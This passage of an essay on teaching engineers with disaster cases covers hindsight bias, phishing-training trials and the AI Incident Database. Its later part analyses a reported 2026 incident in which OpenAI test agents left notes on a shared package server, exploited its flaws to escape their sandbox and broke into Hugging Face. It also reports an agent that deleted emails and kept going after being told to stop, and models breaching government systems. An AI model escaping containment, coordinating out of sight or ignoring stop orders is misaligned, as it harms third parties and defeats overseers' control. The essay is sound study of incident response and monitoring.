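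Hal Arkes and colleagues reduced hindsight bias in neuropsychologists by asking them to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. But asking for too many alternatives can backfire. When Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list ten ways the war of 1814 could have ended differently, the participants found it so hard that they became more convinced the real outcome had been inevitable. A teacher would do better to ask for one or two alternatives. She could also stop the story before the end, as the Carter Racing exercise does, and have students commit to a decision in writing.

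Studying only disasters creates a different bias. Suppose a teacher collects 20 disasters and finds that managers had overruled an engineer's warning in 18 of them. Students will probably conclude that an overruled warning is a strong sign of danger. To check this, they would need to know how often managers overruled warnings on projects that ended well, but those projects are rarely written up.

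Suppose the 20 disasters came from 1,000 similar projects. If managers had also overruled a warning in half of the 980 safe projects, then 3.5% of the projects with an overruled warning ended in disaster, compared with 0.4% of the others. An overruled warning would then be a useful sign of danger, even though 96% of the projects with one were safe. If managers had overruled a warning in 90% of the safe projects, the disaster rate would be 2% with or without an overruled warning, so the sign would be useless. The 20 case studies would look the same in both situations.

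The Challenger flights are a real example, since temperature seemed to make little difference until the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. A teacher can correct for this by pairing each disaster with a similar project that turned out well. Some evidence suggests that learning from both kinds of outcome helps. Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi (2005) found that Israeli soldiers practising navigation improved more when they reviewed both their successes and their failures after each exercise than when they reviewed only their failures. However, the soldiers were reviewing their own experience, and the researchers compared existing groups instead of assigning soldiers at random.

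### Stories against phishing

In a phishing email, the sender poses as someone the reader trusts in order to get a click or a password. Employers send their staff simulated phishing emails as an exercise, and anyone who clicks sees a training page. Researchers can compare training pages if the employer assigns them at random and then counts who clicks on the next email. Those clicks are a form of behaviour, the third of Kirkpatrick's levels, which studies of disaster courses rarely measure.

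Wash and Cooper, in *Who Provides Phishing Training?*, a 2018 paper, used this method to test a story. They sent four fake emails over six weeks to 1,945 staff at Michigan State University. On their first click, people saw either a page of advice, a short story, or no training. Each text appeared under the name of a computer security expert for some people and as coming from a fellow employee for others. Only 421 people clicked early enough to have a chance of clicking again:

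| Page after the first click | People | Clicked again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from an expert | 76 | 14 | 18% |
| No training | 81 | 19 | 23% |
| Story from a peer | 89 | 21 | 24% |
| Advice from a peer | 87 | 22 | 25% |
| Story from an expert | 88 | 30 | 34% |

Wash and Cooper's conclusions are much stronger than their results justify. They conclude that advice works when it comes from an expert and that stories work much better when they come from a peer, and they believe that the training messages caused the differences. But the overall test gave a p-value of 0.2, so if all five pages were equally effective, differences at least this large would turn up by chance in about one trial in five.

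Of the 76 people who read expert advice, 14 clicked again, compared with about 18 if they had clicked at the same rate as people without training. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 18 percentage points better than no training to 8 points worse. People who read the peer's story did better than those who read the expert's story, but people who saw no training did slightly better than both groups.

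The evidence is slightly stronger that a text's effect depends on who presents it. Testing that pattern alone on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. Wash and Cooper acknowledge that chance could explain the differences, and they are right that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect. But they still tell security staff that the main message is clear and to keep giving advice under an expert's name. Doing so is easy and probably harmless, but the trial provides little evidence for it.

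The trial is also only weak evidence against stories. It used a single story, a few sentences long, by someone who had believed an email from a fake IT department and then had to cancel an account. The narrator calls himself or herself stupid, which may have read oddly next to an expert's name. Wash and Cooper matched the two texts on the six lessons most relevant to the fake emails, but the advice covered the other lessons better. Neither text was nearly as detailed as an accident report.

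Wash and Cooper also describe earlier work on comics. Kumaraguru and colleagues found that a comic whose characters explained phishing worked better than ordinary text. Caputo and colleagues then used a similar comic in a larger controlled trial with longer gaps between the emails, and found no improvement.

### Larger trials with disappointing results

The largest phishing trials show how much a brief lesson at the moment of a mistake can achieve, though they didn't test stories. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of fake phishing emails. A control group saw only an error page when they clicked. Four other groups saw training, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

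The paper's summary gives the benefit of training as a 2% reduction in failures, but this means percentage points, and the more exact figure is 1.7. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. Ho and colleagues' statistical model puts the relative reduction at 9.5%. Both figures describe the same small benefit, so a company selling training could truthfully advertise a reduction of nearly 10%.

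The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Without a control group, a company that happened to send emails that were easier to recognize as phishing each month would attribute the drop in clicks to its training.

Part of the explanation is that most people barely read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who saw one and didn't finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or they may have been conscientious people who also read their emails carefully. Finishing a static page brought no such benefit, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. The compulsory annual security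 course doesn't seem to have helped either, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) found that training made employees slightly more likely to fall for phishing emails. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, worked with a large company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks) and the other half on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks), so the trained half clicked 16% more often. The trained half also more often went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

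A questionnaire suggested a reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is a guess. Reading the page was also voluntary, so the trial doesn't show what compulsory training would have done. Ho and colleagues summarise a later study in which the ETH researchers did find small improvements from training. Employees who only got an email warning them about consequences did just as well, so the benefit may come mostly from the reminder.

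The same company tested warnings at the top of suspicious emails. A third of the employees saw no warnings and clicked 3,964 times. Employees who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and a longer warning with reasons worked about as well. The company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant an exercise. Even so, the reduction of nearly two thirds was far larger than anything the training achieved. Like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, the warning came with the problem.

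### From clicks to design decisions

Disaster cases may still help engineers, despite these trials. Lain and colleagues aren't sure that their results apply to companies full of software engineers, and the decisions tested in the trials are very different from engineering decisions.

People take seconds to decide whether to click, usually while trying to do something else. An engineer deciding whether software can replace a hardware interlock may have weeks, and colleagues will check her decision before anyone builds the machine. Her employer can therefore supply the hint that most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed. Design reviewers could ask which past accident the proposal most resembles and why the same thing wouldn't happen again. A class that spends an hour on the Therac-25 also gets several hundred times as much teaching as an employee who closes a page after ten seconds.

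In other respects the engineer has the harder task. Phishing emails are much alike, so employees only had to apply their training to similar cases (near transfer), and it still helped them very little. They also found out about their mistakes at once, whereas a design flaw may stay hidden for years. And an engineer may need her manager's agreement to add an interlock, while anyone can decide not to click.

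A small effect could still matter much more among engineers. A company whose staff click on 12.0% of fake emails instead of 13.8% remains easy to break into, because an attacker often needs only one password. But an engineer who adds an interlock protects everyone who uses the machine, including people with no training. A case study that changed the decisions of two engineers in a hundred could prevent a disaster if those two were working on the system that would have failed.

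Such an effect would be very hard to detect. A study that observed one decision per person would need more than 5,000 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad decisions from 13.8% to 12.0%.

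## The AI Incident Database and disaster cases in AI courses

People apply a lesson more easily when the case resembles their own work, which is a reason to teach AI staff about failures of AI systems as well as failures of reactors and radiation machines. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI, has far more cases than any course could use. But most of its entries summarize news stories and contain much less detail than the investigations that made Challenger or Three Mile Island worth teaching.

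### A catalogue modelled on aviation

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began collecting incidents in late 2018, and the AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, describes the two systems that inspired the database. The NTSB's database of aviation accidents lets users filter cases by aircraft, weather or phase of flight and read what happened. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known security flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.

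An event counts as an AI incident if an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a link to a news article or another public document. An editor reviews it and either adds it to an existing incident or creates a new incident with its own number. Incident 3, for example, covers the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and already had 18 reports in 2020. Collecting several reports helps because people often disagree about whether the technology or the humans were at fault.

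McGregor imagined an engineer building a self-driving car who comes across incident 36, in which a woman in China had been publicly shamed for jaywalking because a camera picked up her photograph on the side of a bus. The engineer realises her own system could mistake a picture for a person, and adds such pictures to her tests. She can do this without knowing anything about the Chinese software, so a news story is enough for some lessons.

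By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. The growth partly reflects how the editors work. In *AI Incident Roundup*, lead editor Atherton (2026) reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, up from 108 in the three months to January, the period covered by an earlier roundup of his. He warns against reading clusters of incidents as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports about an election there led him to search the local press for older cases. The database credits him with 902 new incidents.

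News coverage often treats the counts as a trend. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD's monitor, which is based on a feed of news articles, lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AIID. Because two catalogues of the same thing differ so much, teachers shouldn't present either count as an accident rate.

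### What a news story leaves out

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. They accept the criticism that news stories rarely give developers enough detail to avoid repeating a mistake. AIID editors have only published material to work from, whereas air crash investigators can examine the wreckage and demand documents.

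Newspapers could report that the operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash had been looking at her phone, but it took the NTSB's investigation to explain why the software didn't brake in time. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the crash by Carl Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk in the technology and the organisation around it. He could do this because regulators had published their investigations. Most incidents in the database have no published investigation by a regulator.

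The AIID's editors have tried to fill the gap by asking companies for official responses, which they began to tag in 2023. By March 2025 only 48 incidents had one, and the response rate among new incidents was 5.8%. A response may do no more than acknowledge that something happened.

Even a careful report by the victim can omit the details an engineer would most want. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests models for safety, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch published its own report, now incident 1828 in the database, but didn't name the models or their developers because it hadn't verified which were involved. Students who read the report can't check whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before.

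Companies know much more about their own failures than they disclose. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks they keep quiet mainly because of liability. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to the victim's lawyers. He concedes that, after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed to a shared record as he had hoped.

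McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This is probably realistic, but it could weaken training. If the lawyers pass on only the requirements, engineers will get rules without the accident stories that Kletz wanted attached to them.

The mix of incidents also limits their use in engineering courses. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Many of these are scams or fake political videos, in which the model did what its user asked. In Atherton's batch of 148, the largest group was 27 cases of scams and impersonation, while 11 cases involved AI agents or cybersecurity, and an instructor teaching agent security would find most of her material in those 11.

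Richards and colleagues think the database is better suited to studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to harm. They found that large technology companies often gave no formal response, even when they had both built and deployed the system. Deepfakes by unknown people provoked the strongest demands for new laws. These findings could be valuable in a course for managers or policymakers, but an engineer would learn who is likely to be blamed and little about what to build differently.

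### Where one incident ends and another begins

Unlike a plane crash, many AI harms don't have a specific time and place. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven years of editing to describe the problems this causes.

One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident or one per family, and this choice would greatly change the number of incidents in the database.

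Repetition is another problem. A chatbot with 100 million users that seriously misleads one in 10,000 of them would mislead 10,000 people. The AIID's editors have proposed the term "variant" for an incident that involves the same system, the same causes and similar harm as one already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help editors match new reports to existing incidents. But news reports on crashes of the same car model often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another, so an editor may be unable to tell whether the causes were the same.

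Some harms fall on society without clearly hurting any individual. For example, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is.

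The cause can be even harder to establish than the boundaries. Claiming that an AI system caused a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Incident 1528 is an allegation that a surgical navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation. An investigator would have to know where the system showed the surgeon to be operating, where he was actually operating, and whether he would have done the same without it. The system's logs might help, but Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. Compulsory reporting would therefore not remove all the uncertainty.

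One classification scheme used with the AIID deals with this fairly well. Its annotators record the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of the failure, mark each as known or only potential, and keep the passage of text that supports each judgement. They had done this for 188 incidents by the time of the 2025 paper. A teacher could similarly have students label every cause in a case as known or guessed. Students would find far more guesses in an ordinary AIID entry than in the NTSB's report on Tempe.

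### The Carnegie Mellon class

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, tested the database in the first session of a graduate course on AI and society at Carnegie Mellon University. They suspected that AI failures recur partly because developers haven't heard of earlier ones. For example, Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and six years later Meta's labelled Black men as primates.

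Before the session, students filled in a questionnaire about their background, where they heard about AI, and which value, such as safety, fairness or privacy, they thought most urgent in its use. Most had a technical background, and 73% had no training in AI ethics. They had mostly learned about exciting uses of AI from courses and research, and about worrying ones from social media and personal experience.

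The session lasted 80 minutes. The instructor introduced the database and gave each student a different page of ten incidents, so that they wouldn't all read the latest news. Each student picked one incident and answered six questions about it:

- Who published the story?
- In what field did the incident happen?
- What went wrong?
- Who was responsible?
- Who was harmed?
- What did anyone do about it afterwards?

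Students then formed teams of four, looked for an incident since 2019 that the database did not yet include, and submitted a report on it. The class ended with a discussion of the database's weaknesses. Within three days the students filled in a second questionnaire, which repeated several questions from the first.

Thirty-six students completed at least one questionnaire and 30 completed both. Two thirds said working with the database made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody said it made them less motivated. Before the session, students most often chose fairness and safety as the most urgent values. Afterwards, more chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Several students were struck by how rarely anyone had resolved an incident or faced consequences. Most said they would use the database again, at least occasionally.

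The session did less to teach students what to do about the problems. They still thought machine learning experts had a crucial role in preventing harm, but Feffer and colleagues found that the database had not given students a better idea of how to prevent it. One student wrote that developers should keep the social effects of their models in mind, but wasn't sure how they could do so technically. One would expect this result from short news reports that give many details about the harm but few about the system.

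Feffer and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The sample was small, and the students all came from one university and had chosen an elective on the subject. The study had no control group. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, so students may have wanted to please them. Students also talked to each other during the session, so their classmates may have influenced them as much as the database did. The researchers ask others to repeat the study elsewhere, including with working data scientists.

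The researchers also compared answers by background. Five of the ten students with earlier ethics training chose accountability after the session, compared with one of the 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one class in a hundred. But the researchers compared students in more than one way, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison would show a large gap by chance. Some of the five may also have chosen accountability before the session. The result therefore doesn't establish that the database works better for students who have already studied ethics.

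On Kirkpatrick's scale, the answers about motivation and usefulness are reactions, the first level. The change in priorities is a change of attitude, which counts as learning, the second level, though the evidence for the change is weak. Nobody tested whether students could find a hazard in an unfamiliar system, and the questionnaires could not show what students later did at work.

It is also unclear whether the new priorities were better. Feffer and colleagues suspect that students gave safety a higher priority because the database contained so many accidents with self-driving cars. A class that did the same exercise in 2026 would read many more stories about deepfakes and might end up most worried about fraud. If so, the lesson depends on which incidents journalists reported and editors had time to enter. A teacher can avoid this by choosing incidents that relate to what her students will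 build.

Lack of awareness also probably doesn't fully explain why failures recur. Newspapers around the world covered Google's mistake in 2015, so many people at Meta must have known about it. NASA was also well aware of the Challenger disaster when it lost Columbia.

The repeated failures would still make good teaching material. The experiments on comparison suggest giving students both the Google and the Meta case and asking what the cases have in common. In the Carnegie Mellon session, each student analysed only one incident. Pairs of incidents from different products would probably work better than two crashes of the same car, because students would have to look for a principle behind the details.

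### Old disasters in AI courses

Many AI ethics courses already use incidents without the database. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Natalie Garrett, Nathan Beard and Casey Fiesler, who found that many of the American courses they examined assigned news articles about AI failures. Students have also used the AIID for data. Two groups from George Washington University's business school described their analyses on the AIID's blog in 2024 and 2025, one on patterns in the news coverage and the other on links between the organisations involved. Such projects teach students to analyse a collection of incidents, but not necessarily to understand any one of them.

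Courses on AI safety are more likely to draw on older industries. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which grew out of his work at the Center for AI Safety, has a chapter on safety engineering. The chapter covers the Swiss cheese model, Perrow's normal accidents, high reliability organisations, Leveson's STAMP, and design principles such as redundancy and least privilege.

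The chapter is organised by theory, whereas Saleh's course at Georgia Tech begins with the accidents. Starting with theory gives AI students the general principle in words, so they don't have to extract it from an accident story. But Gick and Holyoak's students gained little from a stated principle when it accompanied a single story, so a teacher who uses the textbook could add two detailed cases to each theory, one old and one about AI. For STAMP, these could be the dose display on the Therac-25 and an AI agent that reports a deletion it never carried out.

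Old disasters have a clear advantage over most AI incidents because their causes are known. The Therac-25 is very different from a language model, but students can trace its fault from the keyboard to the turntable and see which safeguard would have stopped it. From a typical AIID entry, they can learn who was hurt but have to guess the rest. AI incidents are probably better for convincing students that the problem concerns them, and old disasters for teaching them how to analyse it.

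Little is known about whether either kind of case changes what students can do. Feffer and colleagues knew of no earlier evaluation of a teaching tool meant to raise awareness of AI harms. They also cite a 2018 review by Justin Hess and Grant Fore as evidence that few researchers had measured the effects of case studies in American engineering ethics courses, despite the long use of Challenger and Chernobyl as cases.

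### Exercises for people already at work

Security teams often train with tabletop exercises, in which participants hear about an invented incident in stages and say what they would do next. In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first such exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the four-hour exercise. After a second exercise that autumn, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and the government should share information about attacks on AI systems.

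A tabletop exercise avoids some weaknesses of a case study. Participants don't know how the incident ends, so hindsight can't make the right decision look obvious. They also have to use their own contacts and procedures, and may discover that nobody knows who is allowed to shut a system down. But talking about a shutdown is easier than carrying one out, and a playbook produced by the exercises doesn't measure what the participants learned.

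The AIID could supply realistic scenarios for drills. In incident 1542, from February 2026, an agent built with the software OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta, and carried on after she told it to stop. A company could recreate this in a test environment with a harmless agent and dummy files. The engineer on duty sees files disappearing and types a command to stop, which the agent ignores. The engineer then has to find and cancel the passwords and access keys the agent is using.

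This is closer to what pilots do in a simulator than to reading an accident report, and its results can be measured. The company could record how many minutes pass before the agent loses its access and how many files it deletes in that time. To measure the effect of the story itself, the company could have half of its teams read about incident 1542 beforehand and the other half read an unrelated case of the same length. Six months later, both groups would get an unannounced drill with a different fault, such as an agent that keeps sending payments. If the teams that had read about incident 1542 cut off the payments sooner, they would have applied its lesson to a new situation.

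## The 2026 Hugging Face breach compared with the older disasters

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and datasets. Most AI incidents leave behind only a few news stories, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers have all published reports on this one, so a class can study it almost like an air crash. The reports make it fairly clear who saw warning signs and when, but much less clear why people responded as they did.

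### A server that the agents shared

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the models without the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Containment therefore depended on the sandbox around each agent. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

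The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave them an internal server that fetched software packages from the internet. This kept the agents from connecting to the internet directly, but the server was online, and many agents used it with the same login. In May, agents whose training tasks depended on missing files began leaving each other notes on the server, which they could do without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, some agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

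ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating by probing the systems around them, which may have made them more likely to do it again.

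From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

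The research organisation METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Early accounts had described the break-in as a search for test answers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents could already generate the answers, but they believed that the software would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

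### Who noticed what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
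| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face saw many break-in attempts at once | It cut off the agents' access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
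| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack | It informed Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

The responders on 27 June probably had the best chance of preventing the breach. Two weeks before the breach, they knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the server to move through the network. On 5 July OpenAI acted quickly, but it treated the problem mainly as a faulty server. By 8 July, agents had internet access again through a different flaw.

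OpenAI judged these weeks differently in two documents published the same day. Its technical report concedes that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have".

Hugging Face's security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. The attempts ran in parallel so unusually that the team soon ruled out an ordinary human attacker, co-founder Thomas Wolf recalled in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were when it reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only because agents went on to attack its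 systems too.

Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack. Commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. Smartmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports Hugging Face's advice that companies should test a capable model in advance and be able to run it on their own machines. A security team could easily use a drill to check whether it is prepared to do this.

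### How far the record can be trusted

Almost everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Three researchers from METR and Redwood worked at its offices for six days and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, but the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or how well it handled the warnings. Anyone teaching the case as a lesson about ignored alarms therefore relies on the account of the company that ignored them, as a class on Bhopal would if it used only Union Carbide's investigators.

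OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from redactions it flags, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The NTSB rarely has this concern because airlines can't refuse its investigations. According to The Decoder, METR would like future investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, which it expects to take weeks or months.

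Public reports of the breach have also changed. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. He finds such corrections acceptable if they are dated. Teachers should also date any summary of the breach, because early reports can be wrong, as they were about how much fuel had melted at Three Mile Island.

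### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed the package server from the research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the experimental model. It has since announced stricter sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, so that compromising one server should no longer be enough to escape.

Before the breach, OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the estimate may be too optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

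The most interesting change puts the burden of proof on continuing. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Before the Challenger launch, the burden was also on those who wanted to stop, and Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle would fail.

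A later episode suggests that the new rule may be hard to follow. On 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, he claims that the company detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, OpenAI noticed the problem much faster than in July, when its first alert came eight days after the break-in began, but it still took too long to stop the agent.

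### Six old lessons against the facts

Kroll and colleagues published their list of lessons from earlier disasters in July 2026, the month of the breach. They don't discuss the breach, so they can't have fitted the list to it. But the lessons are broad enough that one could find traces of them in almost any accident. A lesson therefore counts as supported below only if the public record documents it.

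| Lesson | One of their examples | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger | Supported |
| Incentives that put growth or schedules before safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Unknown |
| Permanent rush | The submarine Scorpion | Unknown |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Unknown |
| Safe parts taken for a safe system | Chernobyl | Supported in part |
| Responsibility pushed onto others | Uber's crash in Tempe | Supported for decisions, contradicted for blame |

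The evidence is strongest for poor risk perception. Different people at OpenAI knew about the message board, the internet access and the compromised server, but apparently nobody connected these facts before 19 July. OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding didn't include agents working together, even after responders had seen them do it. The record doesn't show whether staff had come to regard escapes as normal, which would be normalization of deviance, or had failed to see what the escapes meant.

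Incentives are harder to assess. The rewards that shaped the models are well documented, but Kroll and colleagues use the term to mean rewards for people, such as bonuses for launching a product. Neither OpenAI nor METR has published anything on whether staff would have been penalized for stopping a test. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports California's allegations that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was foreseeable. The trial might produce evidence about motives.

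Kroll and colleagues use the submarine Scorpion as an example of permanent rush. It sank after the US Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. This looks hasty, but there is no public evidence of a deadline. After the breach, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, at what it calls significant cost. This is weak evidence against a permanent rush, since companies are often more careful just after an accident.

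In a culture of no bad news, people hide problems or managers refuse to hear them. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, the risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. At OpenAI, the news from May didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July, but no published document suggests that anyone suppressed it. It may have got lost between teams, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. OpenAI later published a self-critical report, which is some evidence of openness, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

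The lesson that safe parts can combine to create a hazard fits only some of what happened at OpenAI. In May, the server's file storage and the login both worked as OpenAI intended, but together they gave the agents a way to communicate. The escapes to the internet required security flaws in the server, so it would be wrong to teach students that no component failed.

Pushing responsibility onto others can mean blaming the nearest person, as prosecutors did after the crash in Tempe. OpenAI instead accepted responsibility a day after making the connection, wrote that the incident should never have happened, and did not single out the staff on call. Pushing responsibility onto others can also mean leaving hard decisions to people without the authority or information to make them. OpenAI seems to have done this on 27 June, since it has now promised clearer rules about when to escalate and who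 can stop a run.

Several companies can also be involved in a failure without any of them taking responsibility for it. The agents used a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone. Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's own platform had not been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). That appears to be true, but it shows how an attack can pass through a chain of companies while each correctly reports that its own part was not compromised.

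### Could other companies have given a warning?

Like the Davis-Besse event before Three Mile Island, the events of May and June were precursors, but they left OpenAI about six weeks to act instead of eighteen months. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the package server about one of the flaws. It did so within a day or so because the software industry has a routine for reporting product flaws. AI companies had no routine as established as that for warning each other that agents had started to cooperate and look for a way out.

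Other developers besides OpenAI had similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta had also admitted that a model hacked real systems during testing.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
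|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models enter Australian government sites | June | Unclear | By 28 September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July |
| Meta's model hacks real systems | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August |
| An OpenAI agent uses an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September |

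None of these incidents was public before Hugging Face disclosed its own, so none could have served as a public warning. If Anthropic knew about them in the spring, it could have warned OpenAI months before the breach. If it discovered them only by checking its old tests in late July, nobody could have learned from them in time.

Even a timely warning might have taught OpenAI the wrong lesson. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so the natural lesson was to check that a test has no connection to real systems. An OpenAI engineer who ran that check would have found that the agents had no direct internet access and might have felt reassured. She would have needed the more general lesson that agents in a hacking test may attack anything they can reach, including the systems meant to confine them.

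The Australian case resembles the later breach more closely. A model in training had to find out how much the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it got into a non-public part of a government statistics service, ran commands and downloaded internal files. OpenAI said the model had not reached patient records. On 28 September the company apologised and admitted it should have shared its first findings with the authorities earlier. As in May, the trouble began when an agent couldn't complete its task by permitted means.

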